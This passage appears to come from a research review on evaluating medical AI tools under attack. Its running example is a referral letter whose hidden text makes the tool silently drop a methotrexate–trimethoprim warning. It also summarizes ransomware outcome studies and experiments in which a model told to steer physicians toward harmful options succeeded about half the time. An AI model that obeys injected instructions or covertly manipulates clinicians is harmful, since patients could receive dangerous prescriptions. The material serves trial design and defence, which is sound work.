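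To recover from the letter attack, staff have to restart the software, remove the hidden text from the record, and confirm that the warning about trimethoprim has returned. They also have to find every patient who received a prescription while warnings were missing.

Identifying harmful decisions requires clinical judgment, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful model for doing so. Wu and colleagues took 100 real cases in which primary care physicians had asked specialists for advice, and listed 4,249 actions that someone might plausibly recommend. Three physicians independently rated each action on a nine-point scale that combined its appropriateness with the severity of possible harm. Their ratings agreed closely for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. If experts in the referral-letter trial rated every likely prescription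 before the trial began, knowing which clinicians had the defended version could not influence their ratings.

The ratings also covered harm from leaving out a necessary action. Across 31 language models that were not under attack, omissions made up about half of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. In the referral-letter attack, the tool's own error is an omission, so a judge who looked only for bad advice in the output would find none. The judge can detect the harm by asking what the tool should have said or by checking what the clinician prescribed.

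The rule for combining ratings affects the results too. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all the raters did, and otherwise moved it down a level. This keeps one pessimistic rater from inflating the count, but adding more raters can lower the number of severe errors and never raise it. The referral-letter protocol should fix the number of raters and the rule before anyone sees a decision.

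Counting severe errors can rank models differently from counting the cases that contain them. Wu and colleagues included a reference model that only recommended reassurance. It made 29 severe errors in the 100 cases, fewer than the roughly 40 made by the worst language models. But about 29% of its cases contained at least one severe error, compared with 22% for the worst language model. The referral-letter trial should report both figures, because three dangerous drugs given to one patient and one given to each of three patients produce the same error count but affect different numbers of patients.

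These ratings measure potential harm. Wu and colleagues did not observe what happened to patients, and the raters' judgments may reflect practices at academic hospitals. In the example, the corresponding patient outcome might be hospital admission with a dangerously low blood count within 30 days. Such an admission would be stronger evidence of harm than an expert's rating, but it would be rare even among patients who took both drugs.

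### Patient outcomes in real hospital cyberattacks

Most research on patient outcomes after real cyberattacks covers ransomware that shut down hospital computers. These studies are useful for choosing outcomes, though many are descriptive. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies published up to July 2026, 40 of them qualitative. They found 132 distinct harms in the studies and another 184 in Reddit posts, but they could not combine the studies into one estimate because some reported survival rates, others canceled appointments and others only personal accounts. Their list identifies possible harms but can't be used to estimate how often they occur, because it has no denominator.

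A separate review by Kruse, Dolezel and Shanmugam (2026) in *Cybersecurity in Healthcare* found 22 articles on preventing and handling attacks. Only six had a study design beyond that of a white paper, and many did not report what happened to patient care.

On 13 October 2021, a ransomware attack locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. In *When all computers shut down*, Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024) compared the following eight weeks with the same weeks of 2019, skipping 2020 because of the pandemic. Average weekly surgeries fell from 243 to 143, weekly emergency visits from 2,480 to 2,084, and bed occupancy from 83% to 64%. Heart catheterizations hardly changed (27 a week in 2019 and 28 after the attack).

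Abbou and colleagues also conclude that the attack did not reduce births or outpatient visits, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Outpatient visits fell by about 13%, from 6,640 to 5,801 a week (p = 0.056), and a comparison of two eight-week periods could easily miss a real fall of that size.

The study did not measure deaths or complications, and lower activity is a poor substitute for them. The hospital reduced its activity to protect patients, by postponing elective operations and asking ambulances to take many patients elsewhere. A trial that counted every canceled operation as harm would penalize a hospital for responding well.

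The report is more useful on recovery. The laboratory system returned in the first week after the attack, stored images in the second, electronic records in the fourth, and email after eight weeks. The hospital's recovery time could therefore be anywhere from one week to eight, depending on how recovery is defined. A trial should define it as the return of a specific clinical function. In the referral-letter example, that function is correctly warning about a dangerous prescription.

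Attacked hospitals send patients elsewhere, which can disrupt care at neighboring hospitals too. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked, comparing the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after.

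Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% during the attack. The median wait for a treatment area rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the share of patients who left without being seen rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. Confirmed strokes increased from 22 to 47, but the median time to a brain scan did not get longer (19 minutes before and 18 during). The study had no comparison group of distant hospitals, so other changes that month could explain part of the increase, though this is less likely because levels fell back toward where they had been once the attack ended.

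Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%, so the estimate may depend on very few people. In a trial, a neighboring clinic may be a poor control if it receives the attacked clinic's patients.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on mortality. The study linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older people. An earlier manuscript (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) identified 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The published abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that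 hospital volume fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began with patients who had left before it. Patients in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, because sicker patients stay longer and so are more likely to be there that day. The researchers therefore measured the same difference at matched hospitals in other parts of the state and subtracted it, a method called difference-in-differences. The result is the effect of the attack if, without the attack, the gap between the two groups would have been the same at both sets of hospitals.

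In the published analysis, Neprash and colleagues found that the in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points, a 34% increase relative to the average of 3.74%. When they used hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group, the rate rose by 1.40 points, a 38% increase relative to an average of 3.64%. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first estimate and 0.5 to 2.3 points for the second.

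Leaving out two very large attacks lowered the first estimate to 1.15 points, which was no longer significant at the 5% level. The second estimate fell to 1.26 points and remained significant. Neighboring hospitals had no significant increase in deaths. The analysis is good evidence that ransomware increased in-hospital deaths among Medicare patients already admitted when an attack began, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

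The main estimate in the earlier manuscript was smaller (0.77 points, p = 0.07), but the published results replace it. That manuscript also showed no similar increase in deaths within 30 days after discharge. The longer-term measure may have been too imprecise to show the effect, or some patients who would have died soon after going home may have died in hospital instead. A trial can avoid this ambiguity by counting all deaths within a fixed time after enrollment, wherever they occur.

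McGlave and colleagues put less weight on patients admitted after an attack had begun, because hospitals probably changed which patients they accepted. The same problem could arise in a trial if clinics turned away difficult cases during an attack. Investigators should assign patients to groups before the attack starts and analyze them in those groups.

**Conflicting results from Britain**

The WannaCry ransomware hit the British National Health Service in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals. According to Dameff and colleagues, this analysis found no difference in mortality, but the attack lasted less than 24 hours and technical recovery was fairly quick.

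A side finding in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence that WannaCry itself killed patients. Hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index 7.3 points higher in 2017 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). The index covers the whole year, though the attack was brief, and hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised mortality.

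### Why shutdowns reveal little about altered advice

When an attack shuts down the whole system, staff notice within minutes. They switch to paper, call for help and send patients elsewhere, and the harm comes from working without the system. Staff take none of these protective steps if an attacker silently removes a warning, because they continue to rely on the system. Evidence from shutdowns is therefore of almost no use for estimating the probability that altered advice goes undetected or that a clinician acts on it.

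The research methods are also hard to apply to silent changes. Neprash and colleagues could compare patients before and after an attack because each attack had a discovery date and affected a whole hospital. Silent changes may have no known starting date and affect only a few chosen patients. In a hospital with 10,000 admissions and 300 deaths a year, an attacker who caused five more deaths would raise mortality from 3.00% to 3.05%, an increase too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

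Investigators therefore have to know which cases contain an attack and follow each of those cases through the chain. The mortality results also suggest that death is an impractical primary endpoint for a first trial. Even with 278,301 admissions, the upper limit of the estimated effect in the main analysis was five times the lower limit. The harmful-decision rate is a more realistic primary endpoint, with serious patient harm as a safety outcome.

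### What a defense can cost

Trials need the same outcome measures in cases without an attack, because a defense can also harm patients. Suppose the defended version of the tool holds back suspicious letters until someone has checked them. A hospital sends a genuine letter saying it has started a patient on methotrexate, and the filter holds the letter back because of an odd font. Without a record of the methotrexate, the tool gives no warning when the clinician prescribes trimethoprim, and the patient comes to the same harm as in the attack.

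When attacks are rare, false alarms are a serious problem even for an accurate filter. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains an attack and the filter catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag about 100 ordinary letters for each malicious one. A practice needs to know how long staff take to check those 100 letters and how often a held letter contained something the clinician needed that day.

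In ordinary cases the trial should record four costs:

- Useful advice that the defense blocks: the share of necessary warnings that the original tool gives and the defended version does not.
- Delay: the time from the clinician's entry of a prescription to the advice, including advice that arrives after the patient has left.
- Extra alerts: the number per 100 consultations, and the share that turn out to be correct.
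- Lost trust: the share of correct warnings that clinicians follow, and whether that share falls as the trial goes on.

Making a tool more cautious does not necessarily make it safer. Wu and colleagues measured what they called restraint, the extent to which a model avoids recommending actions of uncertain value, and found that safety was highest at intermediate levels. Instructions that made GPT-5 less restrained improved its safety score. Similar instructions lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less restrained. The study tested 2025 models that were not under attack, so it does not measure the harm a security defense might cause, but its results show why investigators cannot assume that blocking more advice protects patients.

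Adding a second model to check the first can also make the advice safer, but the extra steps could delay it. In the same study, the best systems with three models scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the best single models. However, each checking model received the full input of the models before it, so in the referral-letter example the hidden instruction would reach the checker too. The improvement in ordinary safety is therefore not evidence that such a system resists prompt injection.

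### One combined score or separate endpoints

A technical security score cannot replace a measure of clinical harm. Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, simulated attacks on a network of 100 medical devices and services. As they made clinical work more dependent on the network, their index of clinical impact rose from 1.0 to 7.6, while their measure of technical exposure stayed the same. This had to happen because only the formula for clinical impact includes dependency. The simulation, by employees of a medical security company and a colleague, clearly illustrates the distinction but does not estimate real harm.

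Investigators may be tempted to combine security and clinical performance in one score because it makes versions of a tool easy to rank. For example, the score could be the average of the percentage of necessary warnings the tool gives in ordinary cases and the percentage of altered letters it resists.

| | Necessary warnings given | Altered letters resisted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 90% | 90 |
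| Version B | 99% | 81% | 90 |

The scores are equal, although almost twice as many attacks succeed against version B, and even that difference understates the danger. Suppose the 100 altered letters include 20 for each of five dangerous drug combinations. Version B resists only one of the 20 letters about methotrexate and trimethoprim, but all 80 of the others. An attacker who finds this weakness will use only the methotrexate and trimethoprim letters and succeed 95% of the time against a tool with a score of 90.

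More sophisticated formulas reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Wu and colleagues' overall score is the harmonic mean of safety, completeness and restraint, which penalizes one low value more than an ordinary average does. But a model that scored 50% for safety and 80% for each of the others would get 66.7% overall, the same as a model that scored 66.7% for all three.

Their safety score is also the same whether a model makes one severe error in a case or five. They add up the weights of the errors in each case but cap the total at the weight of one severe error, to keep a single disastrous case from dominating the average.

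A trial with two co-primary endpoints succeeds only if it meets both, so better security cannot make up for worse ordinary care, or the reverse. In the referral-letter trial, the first endpoint could require the defended version to have a lower harmful-decision rate than the original tool when the letter contains an attack. The second could require that its rate in ordinary cases exceed the original tool's by no more than a stated margin.

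The harmful-decision rate under attack is a better co-primary endpoint than the attack success rate. A defense might stop only attacks that clinicians would have noticed anyway, which would lower the success rate without protecting patients. The attack success rate should still be a secondary endpoint, since it helps explain the clinical result.

Requiring two successes makes the trial harder to pass. If an effective defense has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, its chance of passing both is 81%. Investigators may need more participants to offset this, but they do not have to tighten the usual 5% significance level for each test, because a lucky result on one test is not enough to pass the trial.

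The third option is a clinical endpoint with a security minimum. Before any clinician uses the tool, testers attack it within an agreed budget. The tool goes forward only if the attack success rate is below a stated limit, such as 5%, for every type of attack that could cause severe harm. The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, so that a version cannot qualify because testers made only a few attempts. Version B would fail on methotrexate and trimethoprim, whatever its average attack success rate.

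Any such minimum is partly arbitrary, and tools just above and just below it may be almost equally risky. The original tool would also probably fail to meet it, so investigators could not use that tool as the control in a clinic that required the minimum.

The choice of endpoints therefore depends on whether the patients are simulated or real. With simulated patients, researchers can safely attack both versions of the tool, so two co-primary endpoints give the more informative comparison. With real patients, it is better to require the tool to meet a security minimum first, then compare a clinical endpoint with usual care without the tool.

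## Testing how clinicians respond to wrong or manipulated advice

Whether an attack harms a patient depends partly on whether the clinician notices that something is wrong with the advice and whether they act on it. Researchers can measure both in experiments with simulated patients. In one experiment, physicians rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations. In another, where a model steered them toward harmful options, physicians made harmful choices about half the time.

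### How to run the experiment

For the referral-letter tool, investigators might write 20 cases, each with a letter, a patient record and a prescribing decision to make. Before anyone takes part, a panel of experts sorts the likely decisions in each case into correct, harmful and neither. The third category is needed because clinicians often make a defensible choice that the panel would not have made. The investigators should drop cases on which the experts cannot agree, although the remaining cases will then be more clear-cut than those clinicians see in practice.

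A pilot with clinicians who don't have the tool shows whether the cases are too easy or too hard. If 98% of them avoid trimethoprim in the patient who takes methotrexate, removing the tool's warning can do little harm. If almost all of them prescribe it, the case measures only what happens to clinicians who depend entirely on the tool.

Written cases are cheap, but they give the clinician every relevant fact. The physicians in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead spoke with a patient simulated by a GPT-4o voice model, which answered only the questions they asked. In this format, a physician who accepts bad advice about the diagnosis early may never ask the question that would have disproved it. A written case would not show this added harm because it already contains the answer.

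That study also measured how often physicians submitted the wrong diagnosis the software had suggested. Some would have made the mistake unaided, so the measure needs a comparison group of physicians who worked on the same cases without the suggestion.

**Assigning the attacks**

The simplest fair design is to give every clinician both altered and clean letters, in different cases. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, get the methotrexate case with the altered letter, and the rest get it with the clean letter. The two groups switch letter types for the next case. This largely cancels out differences in skill, and nobody sees the same case twice.

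A drawback of swapping is that a clinician who catches bad advice may distrust all later advice, including sound advice in the unattacked cases. Investigators can check for this by analyzing each clinician's first case separately, or avoid it by giving each clinician only one attacked case, at the end.

Investigators also have to decide whether to use stored output or run the model live. With stored output, every clinician assigned to an attack sees the same wrong advice. A live model is more realistic, particularly if clinicians can ask it questions, but it may sometimes fail to follow the attacker's instructions. Investigators should save every exchange and report how often the wrong advice appeared, so that readers can tell whether clinicians resisted the advice or never received it.

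**Blinding and scoring**

Participants should not know which cases contain an attack. If they know the study is about attacks, they will look for them, so investigators usually need permission to withhold the study's purpose until the end. Investigators can still truthfully tell participants that the software makes mistakes.

Hiding the source of the advice can also help, because some clinicians may distrust anything a computer produces. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of software that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung injury. A Turing test asks people to judge answers without telling them whether a person or a machine wrote them. In an attack trial, hiding the source would show how persuasive the advice is apart from the software's reputation. It would also remove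 automation bias, which depends on clinicians knowing that the advice is automated.

Scorers should see only the case and the clinician's final decision. A scorer who reads the conversation will recognize the attack and may judge the clinician more harshly or more leniently.

Investigators must also decide whether to ask clinicians for a plan before showing them the advice. Comparing the first plan with the final one shows whether the advice misled a clinician or the clinician was already wrong. But writing a plan first also makes people think for themselves. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* lists this kind of step among the techniques proposed to keep clinicians mentally engaged. An experiment that uses it may therefore make clinicians look more resistant to bad advice than they are at work. Investigators could ask a random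 half of the clinicians for a first plan and measure the difference between the two groups.

**Suspicion and debriefing**

After the last case, investigators should ask participants whether anything about the software seemed unusual, then whether any advice was wrong, and only then whether someone might have tampered with it. Participants should not be able to change earlier answers, because the last question introduces the idea of tampering. Clinicians who received only sound advice should answer the same questions, since a few of them will report tampering too.

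A button for reporting a fault during the cases is a better measure than a questionnaire, because a doubt that a clinician mentions only there would not have alerted anyone in a clinic.

Investigators should debrief participants immediately, covering the medicine as well as the deception. A physician who has just read a fluent argument for a dangerous treatment might remember the argument and forget where it came from. Investigators should show each participant which advice was wrong and why, then use a short quiz to check that the correction worked. They should also ask participants not to reveal the deception to colleagues who have yet to take part.

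### A conversation that steers the physician

The most direct evidence on deliberate manipulation comes from *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted on 7 October 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with severe brain injuries and other neurological emergencies.

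The physicians worked through anonymized cases, making diagnostic and treatment decisions in sequence with help from a conversational model. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two conditions. The model had instructions to steer the physician toward harmful options in the adversarial condition and toward correct options in the aligned condition. Expert consensus had established which options were harmful and which were correct. The study covered 2,485 decision points at which the model had a specific option to steer toward.

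| | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 43 to 51). The share of correct decisions fell further, by 58 points, because some physicians who did not choose the harmful option still missed the correct one. A trial that counted only harmful decisions would leave out these errors.

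Harmful decisions also seem to have been concentrated in some physicians or some cases. There were about 11 targeted decisions per physician. If half of them fell in the adversarial condition and each had an independent 49% chance of being harmful, only about six of the 225 physicians would have avoided harmful decisions altogether, but 35 did. Some physicians may have resisted more consistently than others, or an early mistake in a case may have led to later ones, as when a wrong diagnosis makes the wrong treatment look reasonable. The choice of defense depends on the cause, since a prompt to reconsider the diagnosis would help only with the linked mistakes.

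Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, writes that only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. That is accurate for manipulation, but it leaves out the 49 physicians who reported something unusual about the model and still made at least one harmful decision. In a clinic, a vague doubt might prompt a call to a colleague, so a trial should record what clinicians do with their doubts.

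**What the comparison leaves open**

The aligned model had instructions to lead physicians to answers experts had already agreed on. No real tool has those answers, so the 2% rate does not describe an ordinary decision support system. The experiment compares a nearly ideal model with a malicious one, so the 47-point difference probably exceeds the harm an attack would add to a tool that already makes mistakes.

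The study had no group working without AI, so we don't know how often these physicians would have chosen the harmful option on their own. If they would have chosen it in 10% of decisions, the adversarial model raised that rate by 39 percentage points and the aligned model lowered it by 8. If they would have chosen it in 25%, the two effects were almost equal in size.

The attacker in this experiment also had a lot of power, since the investigators wrote the model's instructions themselves. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder who had broken into the supplier's servers, might have similar access. Someone who can only send a referral letter would first have to get the model to follow instructions hidden in the letter, and might then control one reply instead of a whole conversation.

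Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection associated with clinical experience, and conclude that expertise and decision-making authority alone cannot make conversational AI safe. The result supports that conclusion for specialists facing a model built to mislead them. It is weaker evidence that experience makes no difference, because everyone in the study already worked in the relevant field, and a comparison with trainees might have found a difference.

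A related experiment on consumer and emotional decisions suggests that satisfaction surveys would not detect such a model. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options before and after talking to an adviser. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim plus established techniques of influence. The two advisers with the hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by a factor of roughly five to eight.

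Most participants still called the two misaligned advisers helpful (86.8% and 78.9% in the financial scenarios). The participants were not clinicians, and choosing a fitness tracker is very different from treating a brain injury. But hospital staff could give similar answers if asked whether they liked a misaligned tool.

### Planted errors and single recommendations

Other experiments test wrong advice, but without an adviser that pursues a goal through a conversation. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarizes, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The investigators inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions that one group received. That group scored significantly lower on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning than the group that received error-free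 suggestions.

Because consultation was optional, the trial measured the effect of having flawed advice available. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who consulted it was about 1.4 times the average (1/0.7), so an average drop of 10 points would mean a drop of about 14 points among them. The average is relevant to a practice that installs a tool, while the larger figure is more relevant to a clinician who uses it daily.

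An earlier study led from the University of Michigan, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), tested models with a systematic bias, including one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. This bias worked like the trigger in a poisoned model, although it was not an attack. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A standard model raised it by 2.9 points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Clinicians who also saw image-based explanations from the biased models could in principle have noticed the pattern, but the explanations did not help significantly, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below that baseline.

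In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations in a randomized study of 111 novice medical students, with a control group that received no explanation. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with the control.

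**Treating sepsis in a simulation suite**

Researchers at Imperial College London tested 38 intensive care physicians in a more realistic setting, a simulation suite with a patient monitor, a chart and an experimenter who played the bedside nurse. The physicians decided on treatment for sepsis, saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or unsafe, and decided again. They wore eye-tracking glasses.

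The physicians rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, and many asked for senior help when the advice was unsafe. They fixated 37% more often on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones, but did not look more often at the accompanying explanations, the monitor or the chart. They seem to have recognized dangerous doses from what they already knew. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a dose that looks normal but is wrong for the particular patient, because physicians would have to recheck the chart to find the contradicting evidence.

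This study was observational and small, and the physicians had stated a plan before they saw the advice. If a tool is usually right, physicians who reject 29% of its safe advice, as these did, lose much of its value.

**Physicians who improved on poor advice**

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a system with naturally occurring errors. They first compared its recommendations with the care that 6,928 patients with sepsis had received. The system did better than the original clinicians overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex decisions to 228 US critical care physicians in a preregistered experiment. Each physician received one of three types of advice.

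Physicians who got simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so in only 31.8%. Therefore, in at least 24.5% of decisions, physicians received poor advice but still chose the optimal treatment. This is at least 36% of the decisions in which the advice was poor, which made up 68.2% of the total.

The 56.3% applies only to that group, not to all 228 physicians. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose optimally in 42.9% of decisions, which was significantly worse. Clear recommendations may have led to better decisions by giving physicians something definite to disagree with.

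The experiment shows that physicians can do better than the software advising them, but not that they would resist an attack. Even the more successful group made suboptimal choices in 43.7% of decisions. A suboptimal choice is not necessarily harmful, so this figure is not comparable with the 49% in the neurocritical care study.

### Why the results differ

Each experiment counted something different, so the last column of the table does not rank the dangers.

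| Setting | Wrong advice | How it reached the clinician | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurocritical care cases | Directed at an agreed harmful option | Conversation | Harmful choice in 49% of targeted decisions |
| Sepsis simulation suite | Chosen by investigators as unsafe | One treatment recommendation | 92% of unsafe advice rejected |
| Complex sepsis decisions | The system's own errors | One simple recommendation | Optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions |
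| Respiratory failure cases | Built-in bias | A diagnosis, with or without an explanation | Accuracy down 11.3 points |

A single recommendation gives the physician one claim to accept or reject. In a conversation, the model can respond to objections, add supporting details, omit inconvenient ones, and try again at the next decision. This may explain the high rate in the neurocritical care study, but no experiment here isolates the effect of conversation. Investigators could test it by giving some physicians a harmful recommendation as a fixed sentence and others the same recommendation from a model that can argue for it.

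The source of the error probably matters as much, because an attacker selects errors that physicians are likely to believe, while an accidental error can be absurd enough for a physician to notice. The complex sepsis cases were hard for the system, but nobody had chosen its wrong recommendations to be persuasive. In the simulation suite, the investigators did choose the unsafe advice, but they were testing whether physicians would recognize danger and had no reason to disguise it.

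A harder case can make physicians either more or less likely to follow bad advice. They ignore it in an easy case because they know the answer. When a case is very hard, they have little knowledge to check the advice against, but they may also be more alert. In the complex sepsis decisions, physicians did not simply defer to the advice. An experiment that used the same attack in easy and hard cases would show where a tool most needs protection.

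Evidence seems to conflict on whether expertise protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of an AI tool for skin disease in which experienced primary care physicians resisted the tool's mistakes better than medical students did. The researcher Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. In neurocritical care, however, experience gave no clear protection.

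Both findings could be right. The gap between a student and a practicing physician is much larger than the gap between two specialists. Knowledge also helps most when the advice contradicts something the physician is sure of, and deliberately misleading advice to a specialist can avoid those points. Investigators should recruit the clinicians who will use the tool and should not assume that results from students give an upper limit on the danger.

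### Training and nudges

All 44 physicians in the trial had taken an AI training course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to planted errors. It does not show whether the training helped, because untrained physicians might have done worse. To measure the benefit of training, investigators would have to randomize who takes the course and then expose both groups to the same errors.

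The same team then tested a behavioral nudge, a small change in how a choice appears that leaves people free to decide. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 AI-trained physicians in a six-case trial. The stated aim was to match physicians' scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice, so a nudge that only made them more suspicious would not achieve it.

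Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A nudge raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject from 50% to 80%, and the share of correct advice they reject from 10% to 15%. Clinicians then catch 6 more errors but reject 49 more correct recommendations. The nudge could still be worthwhile if the errors are lethal and the correct advice is mostly about minor matters. A trial that presented only wrong advice would measure the increase in errors caught but not the increase in correct advice rejected.

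Asking clinicians for their own assessment before they see the advice is a stronger intervention, but it takes more time. It might help against a false diagnosis. It is less certain to help against the referral-letter attack, because a clinician who has already decided on trimethoprim without considering its interaction with methotrexate will write down trimethoprim. A checklist question about interactions would address that error more directly.

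All of these countermeasures rely on the clinician to catch the attack. A nudge designed for accidental errors may fail against an adversary who knows about it, so testers should see the nudge before they write their attacks. For example, if the software shows a warning next to low-confidence advice, an attacker will try to get the false advice rated high-confidence.

### From simulated cases to real care

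More people handle a real prescription for trimethoprim than most of these experiments include. If clinicians in an experiment issue the dangerous prescription in 40% of attacked cases, and pharmacists stop three quarters of such prescriptions, the patient would receive both drugs in 10% of attacked cases.

That calculation fails if the pharmacist relies on the same tool, or on a medication list that the attack has also altered. Colleagues do not always help. In the Imperial College simulation, the nurse's scripted comments, meant to change the physician's dose, succeeded 5% of the time, and a few physicians accepted unsafe advice under this influence. An experiment on the letter attack could include a real pharmacist using the pharmacy's usual software, and record separately what the clinician prescribed and what the patient would have received.

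Other features of real care could make an attack more dangerous than it appears in an experiment. Clinicians at work are interrupted and short of time, and they may have a legal reason to follow the software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found physicians who disagree with AI could be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. No participant risks a lawsuit over an invented patient, so experiments may overstate how readily clinicians would override a tool.

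Experiments also expose clinicians to attacks far more often than routine practice does. If a practice receives 50 letters a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, it gets a malicious letter about every 200 working days. A physician in an experiment might face several in an hour. Repeated attacks give participants more chances to notice a pattern, which would make detection look easier than it is in practice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* points out that vigilance is hardest to sustain when a system has previously performed flawlessly.

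To imitate an attack that follows months of reliable service, investigators could give each clinician 30 cases with sound advice and then one attacked case. This takes hours of a clinician's time for a single observation of the attack. Investigators could save time by assigning only some clinicians to this schedule and giving the others frequent attacks. If both groups detect the same proportion of attacks, frequency probably matters little over a session of that length, although even 30 cases cannot reproduce months of reliable service.

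The form of the tool also limits the comparison. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* contrasts chatbots, which require clinicians to frame the problem, with tools inside the health record that present recommendations unprompted. It suggests that unprompted recommendations might lead clinicians to skip critical thinking. The referral-letter tool also works unprompted, and when the attack succeeds, it displays nothing. Most prescriptions trigger no warning, so a missing warning looks like normal operation.

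Rejection rates for visible bad advice are therefore a poor guide to how clinicians respond to a suppressed warning. The 92% rejection rate in the sepsis simulation depended on physicians seeing a dose they thought was dangerous. To test a suppressed warning, investigators should compare clinicians who have the attacked tool with clinicians who have no tool, using the same patient and clean-looking letter. If 20% of clinicians without the tool prescribe trimethoprim and 35% of those with the attacked tool do, the extra 15 points measure how much clinicians had relied on the tool to check for them.

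An experiment can show that clinicians fail to notice a certain attack, and that a defended version of the system reduces harmful decisions when the same clinicians face the same cases. These findings should transfer to clinical practice better than the size of the reduction, because pharmacists may already catch the errors that the defense prevents. Forecasting patient injuries from the harmful-decision rate also requires data on such later checks.

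## Introducing attacks without endangering patients

Testing an attack closer to a working clinic is more realistic than testing it on simulated cases, but it also brings the attack closer to real patients. The table lists five arrangements from least to most realistic, all using the referral letter with hidden text as the attack.

| Arrangement | What it measures | What it misses | How a patient could still be hurt |
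|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the tool processes stored records of past patients, with hidden text added to the letters | How often the attack removes a warning | Clinicians' reactions and the hospital's current filters | Stored records leak, or an altered letter gets back into a real record |
| Copy: staff or testers use a separate copy of the hospital's system with fictitious patients | Whether the letter passes the filters, and how quickly staff detect the attack and recover | Real workload, and any setting that differs from the live system | The copy has a forgotten connection to a real pharmacy |
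| Shadow mode: the tool runs on live data while its output stays hidden from those treating the patients | How the attack and the defense perform on current letters | Clinicians' reactions | Output appears on a clinician's screen, or a correct warning stays hidden |
| Planted cases: fictitious patient records appear in the working system | What staff do when they believe the patient is real | Effects on anyone's health | An order reaches a real person, or the case takes time from a real patient |
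| Intercepted live attack: investigators attack advice about a real patient and stop it before anyone can act on it | Whether the live tool, filters and alarms withstand the attack | What the clinician would have done | The interception fails |

### Replay, copies and shadow mode

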